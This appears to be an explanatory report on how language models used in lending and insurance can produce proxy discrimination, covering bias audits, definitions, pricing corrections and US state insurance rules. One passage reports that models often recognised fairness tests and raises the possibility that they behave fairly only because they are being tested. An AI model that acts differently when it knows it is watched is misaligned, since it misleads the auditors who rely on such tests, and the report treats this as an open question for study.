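|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Stated | 8.5 |
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Name | 1.3 |
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | City | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Gemma 3 12B | Name | 0.1 (not significant) |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Area's minority share | 12.0 on average |
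| Agarwal and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Area's minority share | 0.6 on average |

Tripathy and Buckmann also tested Llama 3.1 8B and found no gap between names, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. The information in the prompts may be part of the reason, since Tripathy and Buckmann's included a credit score and Agarwal and colleagues' did not. Percentages are also ordered, and the model may have treated a higher one as worse, as in Wu and Xiao's experiment.

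Models may also behave well because they recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of an application under different names and later asked what the request was for. The models identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), 14 models divided money between people asking for help. They nearly always gave everyone the same amount when only race varied, but equal splits became rare and the gaps between groups grew when people's circumstances also varied.

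But Vohra and Ravikiran's models also gave equal ranks to candidates who differed only in a hobby, so equal treatment doesn't prove that a model is hiding a preference. The researchers also found no significant gap in their disguised tests, although the lending tests were too imprecise to rule out a small one. Recognition of the test is also a less likely explanation for Tripathy and Buckmann's result, because Gemma saw one application at a time and had nothing to compare it with.

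It is safest to apply each audit's findings only to the signal and prompt it used. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals for the same group changed both the size and direction of the measured bias.

### Biased reasons and unreliable instructions

Models can also give different reasons for denials even when approval rates are equal. Agarwal and colleagues asked the models to explain each denial by choosing from the nine standard reasons that US lenders report. Mistral denied the original and altered versions of applications at nearly the same rate. But when it denied both versions for Hispanic areas in New York, it gave the reason "Other" in 51.3% of the original cases and 7.7% of the altered ones. An applicant can't correct or dispute "Other". A version of Llama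 adapted for finance cited credit history more often in minority areas, although the prompt contained no credit history.

Instructions were much less effective here than in Bowen and colleagues' study. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama's average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6 but raised Qwen2.5 7B's from 4.1 to 4.6. Telling Llama to act as a fair lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1, and a general instruction to decide fairly and obey the law raised Qwen's to 6.8. For each of the four models, at least one of these instructions also increased the number of state and group combinations in which minority areas got the reason "Other" significantly more often.

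A simple instruction may work better on stated race than on a proxy, because it clearly refers to the race field. This wouldn't explain why Qwen's gap grew when the prompt named the neighbourhood fields. The models also differ greatly in ability, since Agarwal and colleagues tested only small ones, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used one fixed prompt format instead of the one each model was trained on, which may have weakened the instructions.

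There is no benchmark for how large these gaps should have been. Real lenders had rejected every application in the sample, so nobody knows whether the applicants would have repaid.

### Insurance claims

The best insurance experiment is about paying claims rather than setting prices. In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues gave six models photographs and details of 1,388 damaged vehicles and asked them to judge the damage, decide whether the claim was eligible and set the payment. They varied the claimant's recorded gender (male, female, non-binary or not specified) and whether the prompt included a name and a description of the accident. This produced 133,248 evaluations.

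Nine of 432 comparisons between genders were significant after correction, and seven came from GPT-4o. When the prompt included a name but no description, GPT-4o paid claimants with no specified gender $288 more than women, and men $128 more than women. Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Claude Sonnet showed no significant differences. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed one significant difference each, but the correction covered each model and outcome separately, so one or two false positives across the whole study would not be surprising.

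The design is sound in most respects, because each claim serves as its own comparison and the researchers tested several kinds of prompt. Its main weakness is that it used only one name for each gender category (James, Mary, Alex or Taylor). When the prompt included the name, the researchers could not separate an effect of "Taylor" from an effect of leaving gender unspecified. Huang and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, at a setting that allows random variation. They found no sign of widespread bias between men and women in recent models, but they did not study race or proxies.

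*Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) describes a narrower test. The system turns a text description of each policy into an embedding, which a separate pricing model uses to predict claims. The researchers added words about race to the descriptions of 100,000 policies to see whether the predictions changed. They call this a stress test rather than a fairness study, since no insurer would normally include those words. They recommend fixed prompt templates and rules that keep protected attributes out.

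### Case notes and gaps in error rates

Insurers may also want language models to read free text, such as an adjuster's notes. Notes could add bias, but could also explain why someone's record looks bad. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) tested this with 471 clients of a charity for homeless people. The models predicted the best housing each client would reach, on four levels from the street to permanent housing.

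Lee and colleagues measured how often a model correctly identified the people at each level, and how far each race and gender differed from the overall rate. A random forest without notes was 61.2% accurate, with an average difference of 7.1 points. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained further on the charity's records was 70.2% accurate, with the same average difference. When they added a language model's summaries of the case notes, accuracy fell to 68.6%, but the average difference fell to 2.1 points.

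Telling the models which predictor mattered most had mixed effects. That predictor was the best housing a client had reached before 2019, which reflects past inequality in access to housing. For a smaller model without notes or extra training, the hint raised accuracy from 33.1% to 61.5% and the average difference from 2.8 to 4.2 points. For the larger model with notes, accuracy didn't change, but the average difference rose to 6.0 points and the largest difference rose from 9.7 to 47 points. These figures are uncertain because the test set had only about 70 people, so some groups at some levels must have been very small. The notes were also short and heavily redacted, and an insurer's notes may contain far more about a person's background.

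A firm can also try to reduce such differences after the model has answered. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, do this for closed models that reveal the probabilities of their answers. In one task, they ask the model how likely a person is to earn more than $50,000. They also ask which race the person is likely to be, supposing first that the income is above that level and then that it is not. They then train a small separate classifier on these probabilities to make decisions as accurately as possible while keeping approval rates or error rates similar between groups. The training records must include each person's race, but the firm doesn't need it when scoring new applicants.

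The corrected predictions combined accuracy and fairness better than the uncorrected ones in most tests on five datasets, with GPT-4o and three open models. On one income dataset, they also beat fair classifiers trained directly on the original data when there were fewer than 1,000 examples. With more examples, those classifiers did better, so an insurer with a large dataset of its own would probably gain little from the correction.

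The method also depends on how well the language model can guess each person's group. In data on reoffending, it guessed race correctly only 66% of the time, and asking it to guess didn't help. Because the correction changes only the final decision, the model can still give too much weight to a field such as credit tier. Two people in the same group could then get different decisions for no good reason, even if the groups' approval rates match.

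## When using a proxy counts as discrimination

An audit can show how much weight a risk score gives to a field linked to race or sex. Whether that weight counts as proxy discrimination depends on the definition used, and the conclusions differ most when the link comes from a language model.

Three surcharges, adapted from the earlier examples, show the differences. In the first, drivers with poor credit pay more only because poor credit is correlated with membership of a protected group, whose members live near dangerous roads that the insurer doesn't record. In the second, drivers in postcode A pay more because people there drive a lot and the insurer left mileage out. Most of A's residents belong to one ethnic group, but within each postcode the groups drive equally far. In the third, couriers pay about 20% more because a language model suggested it, although the couriers the company insures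 show no extra risk. Most couriers in this example belong to a minority, and the model learned to associate couriers with higher risk from text that disparages them.

### A link and a use

According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst list five ways automated decisions can discriminate unintentionally: the choice of target variable, the labelling of training data, the collection of training data, feature selection, and proxies. Each of the three surcharges fits a different one. Credit tier is a proxy. Postcode is a problem of feature selection, because the chosen columns are too coarse to tell a low-mileage driver in A from their neighbours, and the error falls mostly on one group. The couriers' surcharge is closest to a problem of biased training data. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a British medical school in the 1980s, whose admissions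 program learned from past decisions and repeated the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background.

This list of causes doesn't show which predictors are acceptable. The simplest definition of a proxy is any predictor that is correlated with a protected attribute and affects the score. All three surcharges would qualify, but so would nearly everything else in an insurer's file. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz gives the example of a test for the gene variant behind sickle cell anaemia. The result is correlated with race, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict the disease. The correlation also depends on the population. It could be absent worldwide but strong in Atlanta, so by this definition the same predictor could be a proxy in one sales region and not in another.

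### Where the predictor's value comes from

Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define proxy discrimination more narrowly in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. Under their definition, a neutral practice that burdens a protected group is proxy discrimination only if it is useful to the firm at least partly because it burdens that group.

In one hypothetical case, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic information. The practice also burdens African Americans, but membership is probably not a proxy for race, because it would predict claims just as well among people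 of the same race. An analyst can therefore test for proxy discrimination by adding the protected attribute to the model and checking whether the predictor still helps predict claims.

In the example, credit tier fails this test because its weight drops to zero once the model includes the group. Postcode passes because, within each group, people in A still drive more than people in B. Prince and Schwarcz would call the postcode surcharge disparate impact but not proxy discrimination.

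Real credit data are less clear. Prince and Schwarcz think credit predicts claims mostly because it measures how careful people are, and they cite a study of one insurer, co-written by Schwarcz, in which credit scores did not stand in for income. But the Federal Trade Commission attributed about a tenth of the scores' effect on African Americans' predicted risk to proxying. The phrase "at least in part" in the definition has no minimum, so on a literal reading a tenth would be enough.

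Prince and Schwarcz also distinguish cases by why the protected attribute predicts the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease causes the disease directly. Sex predicts car claims partly because young women drive more carefully than young men, and care is hard to measure. Sex may also predict performance in a job that needs tall people, but only because the employer hasn't recorded height. Recording height would solve that problem, as a column for dangerous roads would in the credit example. In the first two cases, a model that can't use the attribute will rely on substitutes for it, and more data can make those substitutes more accurate. An insurer barred from using genetic tests could infer some of the same information from shopping or television habits.

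### Changing the proxy and nothing else

Causal definitions of proxy discrimination rely on imagining a change to the proxy rather than on correlation. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) starts from a diagram of which variables affect which others. It defines a proxy as a variable that the protected attribute affects and that someone has decided should not influence the score. The score is free of proxy discrimination if its distribution would stay the same when the proxy was set to a different value and everything the proxy affects changed as a result.

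This definition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose living in postcode A makes people drive 2,000 more miles a year, and the insurer charges 5 cents a mile. Dropping postcode from the formula would not satisfy the definition, because living in A would still raise premiums by $100 through mileage. The insurer would have to keep postcode in the formula and give A's residents a $100 discount.

Kilbertus and colleagues also propose a more permissive concept, the "resolving variable", which the protected attribute affects in a way that people accept as fair. In their example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of women than men because women applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women were admitted at a slightly higher rate. Anyone who accepts choice of department as a resolving variable will see no discrimination in the overall gap, and an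 insurer could make the same argument for mileage.

Data cannot settle such arguments. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two causal diagrams can produce exactly the same data even though one contains discrimination and the other does not. The requirement that the protected attribute affect the proxy is also debatable. Tschantz points out that two things can predict each other because they share a cause. For example, good health makes people both cheap to insure and willing to do physical work. Poor credit and group membership may also share a cause.

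### Taking the group out of the price

Insurers need a definition that produces a price, and Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing*, supply one. Let m(x, d) be the expected loss of someone with permitted predictors x who belongs to group d. If the insurer simply leaves the group out, the group-blind price is an average of the group-specific losses:

group-blind price(x) = Σ_d m(x, d) × P(d | x)

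The weight P(d | x) is the probability that someone with these predictors belongs to group d. The formula never asks for anyone's group, but the price depends on a guess at it. The correction replaces these weights with fixed ones that are the same for everybody:

corrected price(x) = Σ_d m(x, d) × P*(d)

The natural choice for P*(d) is each group's share of all customers. Suppose that two groups are equally large, that members of the first cost 100 a year and members of the second 200, wherever they live, and that the second group makes up 80% of area A and 20% of area B. The group-blind prices are

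A: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 200 = 180

B: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120

With equal weights, the corrected price is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150 in both areas, so the whole difference of 60 between their uncorrected prices came from guessing people's group.

The insurer needs data on group membership to estimate m(x, d), but not to quote a price. *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) gives two conditions for proxy discrimination on this definition: the permitted predictors must carry information about the group, and expected losses must differ between groups when those predictors are held fixed. Credit tier meets both, but postcode fails the second because the groups in each postcode drive equally far. The correction would therefore leave A's surcharge in place.

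The corrected prices may not cover the insurer's costs. If the second group's losses in area A were 300 instead of 200, the average customer would cost 190, but equal weights would bring in only 175 per customer. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) mentions that an insurer can choose the weights to close such a gap. In this example, a weight of 60% on the second group would close the gap, with prices of 220 in A and 160 in B.

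Prince and Schwarcz recommend a similar method, which the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor published in 2011. The analyst fits the model with the protected attribute, then sets that attribute to the population average for everyone. This produces the same price as equal weights do here if the formula is additive, but not if it is multiplicative, as insurers' formulas usually are. Treating everyone as half a member of the second group then gives 100 × √2 = 141 instead of 150, so the insurer would collect about 6% too little unless it made a further adjustment.

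Some evidence suggests that the correction matters in practice. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing*, a January 2023 summary of this research, reports that in one car insurance portfolio, standard models would charge young members of one ethnic minority more than they would if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on prices.

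### Whether an accurate proxy is fair

Many insurers would object that the group-blind prices were right, since drivers in area A cost 180 on average. Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), argued in 2022 that life and disability insurers have to match price to risk because customers choose whether to buy cover and how much. In the actuarial sense, unfair discrimination means treating the same risks differently.

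However, the group-blind price does that too. A member of the first group costs 100 in either area but pays 180 in A and 120 in B, because the price reflects the area's average cost, not the driver's own. The corrected price is the same for this driver in both areas, but it is 150 for everyone, whether they cost 100 or 200. In this example, only a price that openly used the group would match everyone's cost, and the law may forbid such a price.

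The insurers have a better argument based on competition. If one firm charges 150 everywhere and a rival charges 120 in area B, the rival will attract B's drivers and leave the first firm with customers who cost 180 to insure but pay 150. But this is a reason to apply the rule to every insurer, because the rival can't undercut anyone if it must also use corrected prices.

Prince and Schwarcz reply to the objection on different grounds. Legislators banned the use of genetic tests, even though the tests predict claims, because they wanted to protect people with bad results. If insurers can recover the same information from a proxy, those people pay roughly what they would have paid without the ban. The legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, whose argument Tschantz summarises, are less sure. They think the law bans even accurate discrimination partly to catch the inaccurate kind and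 partly because openly using race or sex reinforces hostile attitudes, and neither reason applies to an accurate proxy that nobody has noticed.

Whether using a proxy counts as discrimination therefore depends on the purpose of each ban. An accurate proxy defeats the purpose of a ban meant to spread the cost of genetic risks, but may do little to undermine one meant to stop open stereotyping. Neither argument justifies the couriers' surcharge, because couriers don't cost more.

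### When the link exists only in text

Nobody at the insurer connected couriers with a minority, and the claims records contain no extra losses. Only the text behind the language model made the connection. The definitions give different answers on whether the insurer is nevertheless using a protected link:

| Definition | Credit tier | Postcode | Couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any correlated predictor that affects the score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
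| Prince and Schwarcz | Yes | No | No, read literally |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | If declared a proxy | If declared a proxy | If declared a proxy |
| Lindholm and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

Under the first and third definitions, the origin of the weight does not matter. Changing a driver's occupation from courier to clerk changes the premium, and that is enough to count as proxy discrimination if someone has declared occupation a proxy and group membership affects who becomes a courier.

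Prince and Schwarcz's definition awkwardly excludes a surcharge that doesn't help to predict losses. Such a surcharge isn't useful to the insurer, so its usefulness can't come from a link to a protected trait. They assumed that AI starts without any theory and learns from outcomes which predictors work. A language model that suggests a weight before seeing any claims is closer to an old-fashioned underwriter. Prince and Schwarcz cite research that found no statistical support for redlining (refusing to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods). They also cite a 1977 article that described the ethnic and occupational characterisations in underwriting manuals as "certain to give offense if publicly stated". A language model may well have learned from manuals like these.

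Their definition does cover the surcharge if the insurer finds out, because they accept that an algorithm's discrimination can be intentional when someone knows about it and keeps using the algorithm. Unfortunately, this makes it safer for the insurer not to check.

Under Tschantz's broader reading of the definition, the question is whether the link between predictor and group caused the predictor's use. An auditor could test this by training one model on data that contain the link and another on data that don't, then comparing the predictors they use. For a language model, that would mean removing the link from an enormous body of text and retraining, which few insurers could do. Tschantz also considers counting links that exist only in someone's mind, which would cover prejudice learned from text, but warns that this would let bigots "think proxies into existence".

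On the actuarial definition, the surcharge isn't proxy discrimination even if it comes entirely from prejudice. Couriers cost the same whichever group they belong to, so the second condition fails. The same gap affects the correction. Suppose that a language model's prior raises the expected losses of both groups in area A by 30, to 130 and 230:

| Price | Area A | Area B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
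| Group-blind, from records alone | 180 | 120 | 60 |
| Corrected, from records alone | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Group-blind, with the prior | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| Corrected, with the prior | 180 | 150 | 30 |

The correction removes the inference about people's group but not the imported association of 30, because it changes how the formula weights the two groups' losses and not the losses themselves. The second group, which lives mostly in A, now pays 174 on average and the first group pays 156, so the gap is 18, half of the original 36.

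With these numbers, the error would also be easy to miss. Drivers in A cost 180 on average and the corrected price there is now 180, so an actuary who compared premiums with claims in A would find that they match. If the prior had instead raised the second group's losses by 30 in both areas, the corrected price would be 165 everywhere. The correction can therefore stop an error about a group from creating a price difference between areas, but it can't stop an error about an area from doing so.

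### Measuring the proxy effect

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes two common tests. The first, the Federal Trade Commission's, compares weights with and without the protected attribute. The second checks how well the permitted predictors can predict the attribute. It depends less on the choice of pricing model, but shows only that proxy discrimination is possible.

An elicited prior can make the first test misleading. In the credit example with 100 policies, a model fitted to the records alone gives tier a weight of 0.10 when the group is left out and zero when it is included, which clearly indicates a proxy. With the language model's prior, including the group lowers the weight only from 0.175 to 0.14. An auditor would conclude that only about a fifth of the weight comes from proxying, although none of it reflects an effect of credit.

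Insurers have found it hard to apply fairness measures from machine learning. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026) complain that these are in abstract units and don't show which customers are affected. Two recent approaches are closer to actuaries' own methods. One, by Lindholm and colleagues, measures proxy discrimination through its contribution to the variance of prices, according to *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026). The other, by Abootalebi and colleagues, splits the effect of each predictor on the price into a direct effect and a proxy effect. With two groups, the proxy effect of a small change in a predictor is

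proxy effect = change in P(second group | x) × [m(x, second) − m(x, first)]

In the example, moving from B to A raises the probability of belonging to the second group by 0.6, and the groups' losses differ by 100. The proxy effect is therefore 60, which is the whole difference in price, so the direct effect is zero. The method works on a model that the insurer has already fitted, and it measures both effects in money.

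Abootalebi and colleagues tried it on two insurance datasets with gender as the protected attribute. In the first, on car insurance, the odds that a driver was a woman fell by about 10% for every ten years of age. The proxy effects were weak but systematic in both datasets. They may be larger for race, which is often more closely tied to where people live, but the study did not examine race.

This method also misclassifies what the language model adds. With the prior, the group-blind prices in A and B differ by 90, which the formula splits into a proxy effect of 60 and a direct effect of 30. An insurer that reported these figures would present the imported association as a real effect of the area.

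### Conflict with group fairness

One group can pay more than another even when prices involve no proxy discrimination. Demographic parity, the best-known group criterion, requires prices to have the same distribution in every group. If one group drives more, charging by mileage violates demographic parity even when mileage is the true cause of the losses.

Removing proxy discrimination can widen the gap between groups' average prices. Suppose two groups are the same size, and low-mileage drivers cost 100 in the first and 200 in the second. High-mileage drivers cost 100 more in each group, and 20% of the first group and 80% of the second have low mileage. The group-blind prices are 180 for low mileage and 220 for high, so the second group pays 24 less on average. The corrected prices are 150 and 250, so the second group pays 60 less. The group-blind discount for low mileage was smaller because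 low-mileage drivers were more likely to belong to the costlier group.

In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), Lindholm and colleagues construct a case in which the protected attribute does not help predict losses once the permitted predictors are known. One predictor determines the expected claim, and another affects only how much claims vary. Setting the price equal to the expected claim violates demographic parity and two other popular criteria. One requires price and group to be unrelated among people with the same claims, and the other, called sufficiency, requires claims and group to be unrelated among people who pay the same price. Demographic parity fails because the first predictor has a correlation of just 0.1 with the group. If demographic parity were required, a competitor whose customers showed no such correlation could still use the predictor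 freely, which Lindholm and colleagues think would distort the market.

Sufficiency fails in their example only because one group's claims are more variable at the same price. Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, use a weaker version that looks only at averages, which the same price would satisfy. They combine it with the requirement that premiums cover costs. A price is "multicalibrated" if, among people who pay p, those in every group cost p on average:

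average loss (price = p, group = s) = p, for every p and s

An insurer can make a price multicalibrated by comparing premiums with claims within each group and price band and correcting the difference, with smaller corrections where there are few claims. Denuit and colleagues intend the method for sensitive attributes that an insurer may lawfully use, such as health in some markets, or for a true risk factor that is correlated with gender. Except in special cases, a price that is multicalibrated for a protected attribute must depend on that attribute, so the method can't be combined with a ban on using it. They also note that no price can satisfy both demographic parity and full sufficiency unless claims are unrelated to the group.

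Multicalibration and the actuarial correction lead to different prices for areas A and B. The group-blind prices of 180 in A and 120 in B are multicalibrated by area because they equal the average cost in each, but the corrected price of 150 for both is not. An insurer could therefore present multicalibration by postcode as proof of fairness while charging the prices that Lindholm and colleagues consider discriminatory. The same check would still reveal the language model's error in the group-blind price, since drivers in A would pay 210 but cost 180.

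## What insurance law requires of a rating factor

In most US states, a rating factor is lawful if the price differences it creates match differences in expected cost. Whether the factor is a proxy for race usually doesn't matter. For the three surcharges discussed earlier, this test gives almost the opposite results from Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination. The credit tier surcharge passes because drivers with poor credit cost more to insure on average, even if the only reason is where members of a protected group live. The postcode surcharge also passes. The couriers' surcharge fails because couriers cost no more to insure than other drivers.

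Some states also ban particular predictors, and Colorado and New York have added rules about external data and algorithms. The following example shows how the rules differ. A car insurer gives a language model 40 candidate predictors. The model ranks credit tier and occupation near the top, and the insurer files both with the state as rating factors.

### Excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory

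Congress left insurance regulation mainly to the states in 1945, and nearly all of them require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An excessive rate gives the insurer an unreasonable profit, and an inadequate one brings in too little to pay claims. Both tests concern the overall level of prices, and the test for excessive rates can be weak. *Michigan bill would strip rate-excess shield from insurers* (Santiago, 2026) reports that competition currently protects Michigan's car and home insurers from a finding that their rates are excessive, and that a bill would remove this defence.

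The third test is whether a rate is unfairly discriminatory, meaning that differences in price don't reflect differences in expected losses and expenses, within practical limits. If couriers and nurses each cost $570 a year to insure, charging only couriers $684 is unfair, even if nobody at the insurer has considered who works as a courier. Life insurance has a similar rule based on life expectancy. Carlton Fields' *New York Department of Financial Services Plays Pit Boss for Consumer Protection* describes the New York regulator's position that buyers with the same life expectancy, needs and circumstances are similarly situated and should get the same terms.

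Read literally, this standard creates a problem for insurers that want to remove proxy effects. In the earlier example, drivers cost 180 on average in area A and 120 in area B, and the correction of Lindholm and colleagues charges 150 in both. Those equal prices don't reflect the difference in average cost, so a regulator could in principle call them unfairly discriminatory. This is an inference, and the risk may be small, since regulators don't require insurers to use every predictor that works.

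### What counts as actuarial justification

A rating factor's actuarial justification is the evidence that it corresponds to expected costs. The Actuarial Standards Board, which sets professional rules for US actuaries, covers this in its standard on risk classification, No. 12. Under the version it adopted in 2005, an actuary should choose characteristics that are related to expected outcomes such as claims. The actuary can show the relationship with actual or reasonably anticipated experience. Both statistical analysis and expert opinion count as evidence. The actuary doesn't have to show that the characteristic causes the losses.

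An insurer can therefore use credit tier without knowing why it predicts claims, which even the Federal Trade Commission could not establish. The credit tier surcharge passes for the same reason.

The language model's ranking probably does not qualify as "expert opinion". The actuary may use only reliable sources, and in Zou and Liu's tests even elicited priors, which contain much more detail than a ranking, often failed to improve predictions. A human expert can also point to the claims or studies behind an opinion, and an actuary can check them. A ranking might reasonably prompt an actuary to look for evidence, but it probably can't serve as that evidence. This too is an inference, because the standard does not address language models.

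The standard also favours characteristics that an insurer can determine objectively. Credit tier and occupation mostly meet this condition. A language model's rating of how cool a car is, as in the Actuaries Institute's trial, would be less likely to meet it, particularly if the model gave a different rating when the analyst asked again.

### When a regulator sees the evidence

States differ in when an insurer has to submit its rates. Under "prior approval", the insurer must wait for the regulator's consent before charging new rates. Under "file and use", it can charge them once it has filed them, and under "use and file", it can charge them before filing. In Missouri, insurers submit non-commercial casualty rates within ten days after the rates take effect, under the Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance's *20 CSR 500-4.100 Rate Regulatory Law Interpretations*.

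Car insurers in New York could previously raise their overall average rates twice in 12 months without prior approval, provided the total increase stayed below 5%. Since 27 November 2026, every increase has needed prior approval (Simpson, 2026, *New York Finalizes Rule Requiring Prior Approval of Auto Rate Increases*). Trade groups argued that flexibility keeps the market competitive and insurers solvent. A limit on the average does little to protect small groups. If couriers are 4% of an insurer's customers and pay average premiums, a 20% surcharge on them raises the overall average by only 0.8%.

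Under any of these systems, the three-part standard applies to the rate, not to how the insurer arrived at it. Unless the regulator asked, an insurer could therefore submit good statistical support for credit tier and occupation without mentioning that a language model had picked them.

### Approved lists and banned factors

California restricts which predictors car insurers can use, even when an insurer has evidence for others. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, rates must depend mainly on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience, in that order of importance. The insurance commissioner can approve optional factors that are related to the risk of loss. Using any criterion without approval is itself unfair discrimination, which gives the term a second meaning in California that doesn't depend on cost.

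Neither credit tier nor occupation is on the approved list, although insurers have offered discounts to members of some occupational groups. The insurer in the case above could not use either as an ordinary rating factor in California, no matter how many years of claims data it submitted.

Regulators can also withdraw a factor they have approved. In September 2026 California's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, proposed removing marital status, an optional factor since 1996, according to Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026). Lara argued that rates should depend on driving risk and not on personal circumstances. His argument is about which predictors are acceptable, so evidence that married drivers claim less would not answer it.

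Schwarcz, quoted by Green (2026) in *AI in the boardroom*, warns that banning obvious proxies leads a machine-learning system to use less obvious ones. California's approved list limits this substitution, because each new proxy would need approval. A state that bans only a few named factors lacks this protection.

In November 2026, Missouri proposed requiring actuarial justification for all car insurance rates by 2028 and banning surcharges on drivers who were not at fault in an accident (Romero, 2026, *Missouri targets not-at-fault surcharges in auto rate overhaul*). The rule would also define when car insurance rates are unfairly discriminatory, according to the Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Summaries of Proposed Rules*.

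The ban on surcharges partly continues Missouri's existing rule on rate increases, which already treats some surcharges for accidents that were not the driver's fault as unfairly discriminatory. A companion amendment would confine that rule to policies issued or renewed before 2028. The general requirement for justification seems to be the larger change. If Missouri adopts it, insurers could keep credit tier and occupation in the rating plan but would need evidence for both. The ban on surcharges for not-at-fault accidents would apply even if those accidents predicted future claims.

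### Colorado's test of proportion

Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) goes beyond the ordinary standard by making the burden on protected groups part of the test. It bans unfair discrimination in marketing, underwriting, pricing, claims handling and other insurance practices. The attributes it protects are race, colour, ethnicity, national origin, sex, gender identity and expression, sexual orientation, religion and disability. Title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial insurance are exempt, but the law covers some small-business policies with annual premiums of $10,000 or less.

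The act's definition of unfair discrimination includes the use of external consumer data, or of an algorithm or predictive model that uses such data, when three conditions hold:

1. The data or model is correlated with a protected attribute.
2. Its use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group.
3. That outcome exceeds the "reasonable correlation" to the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs.

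The third condition is the hardest to apply, because the act gives no formula. One plausible reading compares the group's extra premium with what the losses support. Suppose that 40% of a minority and 20% of other drivers have poor credit, and that the insurer adds 30% to a $600 premium for poor credit although its losses support only 20%:

| | Minority average | Other drivers' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
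| Premium with the 30% surcharge | $672 | $636 | $36 |
| Premium with the 20% surcharge | $648 | $624 | $24 |

On this reading, $12 of the gap exceeds what the correlation with losses supports. If the additional ten points came from a language model's prior, the whole $12 would be an imported association. The remaining $24 would be allowed, even if credit predicted losses only because of its link to the minority. Colorado's definition would therefore cover the couriers' surcharge if most couriers belong to a protected group, but probably not the credit tier surcharge from the earlier example.

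The act names both credit scores and occupation as external consumer data. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), which implements the act, lists credit scores but not occupation for car insurance. Occupation is probably still covered, because the list only gives examples. The act exempts traditional underwriting practices from testing, except as part of testing a model that also uses external data. An insurer that puts occupation in the same model as credit tier would therefore have difficulty relying on the exemption.

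It is less clear whether the act covers the language model. The act defines an algorithm as a computational or machine-learning process that informs human decisions in insurance practices, and ranking predictors for a pricing model seems to fit. But the regulation covers algorithms that use external consumer data, and the language model in this case received only the column names. The insurer would have to list the finished pricing model in the inventory the regulation requires, though it is debatable whether the language model needs its own entry.

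Since 15 October 2025 the regulation has covered private car insurance and health benefit plans as well as individual life insurance. Insurers must have a system for finding and correcting unfair discrimination, with board oversight, documented testing and annual reports. Car insurers' first full compliance reports were due on 1 July 2026. The act protects many attributes, but the regulation requires insurers to look for unfair discrimination only by race.

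The regulation also refers to quantitative tests that the Division will establish. A 2023 draft would have required life insurers to estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from name and location, then check their underwriting decisions for unfair discrimination (Troutman Pepper, 2023). The Division had adopted no testing rule by 10 June 2026, when it reissued a bulletin excusing life, car and health insurers from describing such tests in their reports. The exemption lasts until the Division adopts a testing rule, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. As of December 2026, there appears to be no prescribed test for any of the three lines. The act's general ban on unfair discrimination applies even without testing rules, so an insurer could still break the law without failing a test.

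### New York's three steps

New York took a stricter position without passing a new statute. In July 2024, its Department of Financial Services issued a circular letter on external consumer data and AI systems in underwriting and pricing. Alston & Bird (2024) describe the assessment in the letter as mandatory, while Gaul and Potesky (2024), in *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance*, present the letter as stating the department's expectations. Either way, an insurer that ignored it would risk a dispute with its regulator.

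The letter first requires actuarial support. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* that an insurer should base its use of external data on actual or reasonably anticipated experience and show a significant and rational link to risk. Requiring a rational link goes further than the actuarial standard, which accepts correlation. But a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any predictor, so the statistical part of the requirement is the more useful safeguard against a bad ranking.

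The insurer must then look for unfair effects, in three steps that Mayer Brown (2024) set out:

1. It assesses whether the data or system has a disproportionate adverse effect on similarly situated customers or on a protected class.
2. If it finds one, it looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If there is none, it has to change its plans.
3. If there is an explanation, it searches for a less discriminatory alternative and documents the search.

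Gaul and Potesky add that the insurer should repeat the search at least once a year. These steps closely follow disparate impact law, the subject of the next section.

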